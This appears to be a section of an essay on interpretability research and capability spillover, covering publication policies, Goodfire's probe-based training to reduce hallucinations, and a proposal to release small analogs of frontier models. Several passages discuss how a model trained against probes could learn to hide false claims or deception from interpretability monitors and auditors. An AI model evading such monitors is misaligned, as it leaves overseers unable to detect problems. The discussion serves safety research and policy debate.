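No interpretability organisation appears to have published a policy of studying only small, old or toy models to limit capability spillover. Anthropic said it did not plan to train deception into models capable of serious harm, which is fairly close to such a policy, but the purpose was to keep the experiment itself safe. Organisations and researchers who have stated rules about spillover mostly restrict what they publish or how others use a technique.

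Timaeus, a non-profit research group launched in 2023, studies how structures form inside neural networks during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that it hopes will explain how large networks learn. At its launch, it acknowledged that fundamental progress in its field could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term. It also acknowledged that some of the scientists it planned to bring into AI safety might contribute to capabilities. It said it was seeking advice and promised to have arrangements for managing the risk by the end of the research round then under way.

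When a reader asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default, a team member replied that this was already its policy. The group decided project by project whether to publish, and it judged that none of its priorities at the time posed a significant risk. Another reader thought this kind of research should have a strong presumption in favour of publication.

Timaeus began with small systems for a scientific reason. It was looking for sudden changes in how a network learns and could show conclusively that they occur in toy networks. Starting small would do little to limit capability spillover if the theory succeeded, because the theory, like the work on grokking, concerns training in general. The group's case-by-case review suits this risk better than a size limit would, though outsiders have to trust the group's judgement.

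Hobbhahn and Chan's differential publishing, from 2023, is the most detailed of these rules. They distinguished four levels of publication, each with more readers than the last: sending a private document to a few trusted people, posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, putting a paper on a public preprint server, and submitting it to a major conference. The two forums probably have the highest proportion of readers who care about alignment, while most readers at a conference care more about capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems, so a researcher can often get much of that benefit without a large audience.

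Their advice hardly depends on the size of the model. Someone who discovered a fundamental insight in a two-layer toy network should at first share it with only a few people, even though a small-models rule would permit the project. Someone who found an ordinary circuit in a huge model could publish it, but the rule would have forbidden that work.

Hobbhahn and Chan recognised that researchers can't fully control who reads their work. A post on a specialist forum can spread, as Nanda's clock-arithmetic study did after he described it on Twitter. They also noted that holding back has drawbacks, because publication brings feedback, gives newcomers a way to get noticed, and encourages people to check their results more carefully. They advised anyone unsure whether to publish to ask someone more senior, which assumes that senior researchers can recognise a dangerous finding. Nate Soares's proposed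 closed network depends even more on trust.

### Features as Rewards: a small model and a general technique

For limiting capability spillover, the choice of model can matter less than the choice of problem. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, used probes to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to hallucinate fewer false claims. A rule allowing only open-weight models would permit this research, as would a limit of 30 billion parameters.

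Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and much of mathematics. Checking a long history essay is slower and more expensive. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when its output sounds confident. The Goodfire team used this information as an inexpensive substitute for checking every fact.

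The researchers started with about 20,000 prompts that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemma wrote the answers, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them using web search. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate the probability that each claim was false.

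When the second probe flagged a claim, they asked Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, which they had trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model scored each correction for legibility and relevance. These scores were multiplied by the probe score, so an unreadable correction with a legibility score of 0 received a total score of 0, even if its probe score was 0.9.

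The team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training received only a score for the text it had written. If they had run the probes on the model in training and adjusted its weights directly to satisfy them, it could have learned to represent false claims in a way the probes no longer detected. With the frozen copy, it could still have learned wording that evaded the probes, but in practice writing better corrections seems to have been easier. The probes also continued to work on the trained model's own activations.

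The complete system, which generated 32 versions of each correction and chose the best, reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 that the original model would have produced, there were:

- 10 fewer because the trained model made fewer false claims in the first place
- 35 fewer because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate
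- 13 fewer because Gemma successfully corrected or retracted the claims themselves

The training accounts for only part of the headline figure. According to Goodfire's own summary, also called *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections from the untrained model already gave about 25 of the 35 points in the second group. Without monitoring, the model's own false claims fell by only 10%.

The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original's, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. It also made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague. But the monitoring probes caught only 56% of its hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly. Gemini provided the training labels and graded the final results, so a mistake it made consistently could have inflated the score. Prasad and colleagues checked a sample by hand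 to reduce this risk.

The method appeals to developers mainly because it is cheap. Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much.

As with other probes, another company would have to train new probes for its own model, but it could follow the same procedure. Prasad and colleagues note that the model supplying the rewards doesn't have to be the one in training. They want to use the technique on other behaviour that is hard to check, such as excessive agreeableness, and to make code and reasoning less wordy without reducing performance. For this kind of research, *b*, the share of capability harm that remains after moving to a weaker model, could be close to 1. This is a guess, since the published experiment used one fairly small model and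 the Gemini probes failed on long prompts in ways that tests on short ones hadn't revealed.

### Keeping a technique out of frontier training

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said that developers should not yet use the technique to train a frontier model. He was mainly worried about oversight, because training a model against interpretability tools might teach it to hide problems from them. Anthropic and others hope to use such tools to examine finished models.

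McGrath's condition was that training with these techniques must not make it harder for auditors to use interpretability tools to find problems. He suggested testing this through auditing games, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it. His colleague Dan Balsam added that he wouldn't currently use the technique to make a model less deceptive. He preferred to use it on problems such as hallucinations, where researchers can measure the result carefully and mistakes matter less.

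Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) suggests that developers could meet the condition by using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, while testing tools can be slow and thorough because a developer may need them only once before release. McGrath admitted that this wouldn't guarantee independence. The most successful tools make similar assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

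His condition addresses a different harm from capability spillover. Hobbhahn and Chan described this harm in 2023 as leaking the alignment test set. If companies train their models to pass the available tests for deception, the tests no longer show much about forms of deception that nobody anticipated. A size limit wouldn't prevent this, because researchers can develop the training method on a small model and a company can apply it to a large one.

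McGrath's rule also doesn't bind anyone outside Goodfire, and the company has published the method. Critics and defenders disagreed about how easily a frontier developer could adopt it. One interpretability researcher expected companies to find the method annoying to adopt and to bother only for a significant gain, because training systems are complicated and a failure is expensive. Someone else in the discussion said they could make the changes in a few days at most. If the second estimate is closer, the main thing keeping the method out of frontier training is each company's own judgement.

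Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". One critic argued that companies tend to use any method that improves their models unless somebody has shown that it causes harm, when they should first have to show that it doesn't.

The researcher who thought adoption would be annoying agreed that the method might damage some tools but wanted more research to find out which. They worried more about retraining a probe repeatedly during training than about using a fixed one, because repeated retraining might eventually remove everything a probe could detect. They also guessed that using the technique purely for capabilities, for example to produce tidier code, would damage auditing less than using it to make a model safe. If so, the use that best preserves the safety tools may also contribute most to capability spillover, which would make it harder to limit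 both harms.

Early evidence is mixed on whether models learn to hide from probes. Balsam acknowledged that the research organisation FAR AI had found set-ups in which they did, but Goodfire's own experiment shows that this doesn't always happen. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends some forms of this kind of training on the grounds that human compassion seems to work in a similar way. People feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy, so a reward can apparently depend on an internal belief without destroying it.

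### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire has strong reasons to want the technique to spread. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Balsam said in the interview that Goodfire's contracts start in the seven figures. Anthropic took part in an earlier $50 million funding round, and Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reported that Goodfire was working with leading model developers.

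Critics suspected that Goodfire's investors expected the company to help train frontier models. McGrath replied in an online discussion that this was highly unlikely, because only a few companies build such models, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could copy the technique and stop paying. One critic found this partly reassuring but thought that a frontier company might buy Goodfire.

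McGrath also declined to promise that Goodfire would never sell to leading AI companies. He wanted to be able to offer them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, and any alignment technique that eventually met his standard. He thought it might also make sense to sell techniques that helped with alignment but produced a small, limited gain in capability, such as techniques for reducing hallucinations. His rule therefore allows some capability spillover, and Goodfire, which has a financial interest in the decision, would decide how much is acceptable.

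Goodfire holds back some of its research, for both safety and commercial reasons, according to McGrath. The safety concern is that if a line of work turned out to be dangerous after the company had published everything except the last step, it would be too late to withdraw the rest. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular omission, so they can't easily judge how cautious the company is.

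### Releasing small copies of frontier models

Upadhyay and colleagues, like supporters of a restriction, want safety researchers to use small models, but for nearly the opposite reason. In 2025 they proposed that governments require any company releasing a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it. The company would train the analog on the same data as the frontier model, then train it to imitate that model (distillation).

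An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original. The company would release the analog's weights one to three months after the frontier model, under a licence that allowed wide use. The delay would give the company time to check whether people could misuse the analog or learn too much about the original from it. Releases would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory after that, with possible fines for companies that didn't comply.

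| Size of frontier model | Smallest permitted analog | Largest permitted analog |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion parameters | 0.8 billion | 8 billion |
| 1 trillion parameters | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 14 billion | 140 billion |

The analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 could therefore far exceed a 30-billion-parameter limit. Upadhyay and colleagues estimated that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. If cost rose in proportion to size, an analog with 140 billion parameters would cost about $1.6 million.

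The proposal's main safety advantage is that an analog would share its training data and general design with a particular frontier model. Findings would probably transfer better than those from outside research on Pythia, which has an older design than any current product and different training data. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on experiments that moved steering vectors between models, though most of these involved models of fairly similar size. They also admit that some frontier behaviour may not appear in the analog at all. Researchers might then find no sign of deception in an analog and wrongly conclude that the original is safe.

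The same similarity would probably also help capability findings transfer. In the value model, an analog is likely to raise both *a* and *b* compared with Pythia, and the proposal gives no reason to expect *a* to rise more.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, count faster innovation, stronger competition and the acceleration of AI progress among the benefits of an analog model. Their precedent is Meta's Llama models, which researchers used in more than 60 published studies of safety testing, defences and interpretability. They also welcome the most popular version's over 7.7 million downloads. Most of the people who downloaded it were presumably not doing safety research, and an analog would be available to all of them too.

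The additional spillover might be modest now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A company that wants a strong model to experiment on can already download one, so an analog with 14 billion parameters might add little to what the company could learn. Safety researchers would gain a close relative of a particular closed model that millions of people use, which they can't get from existing open-weight models.
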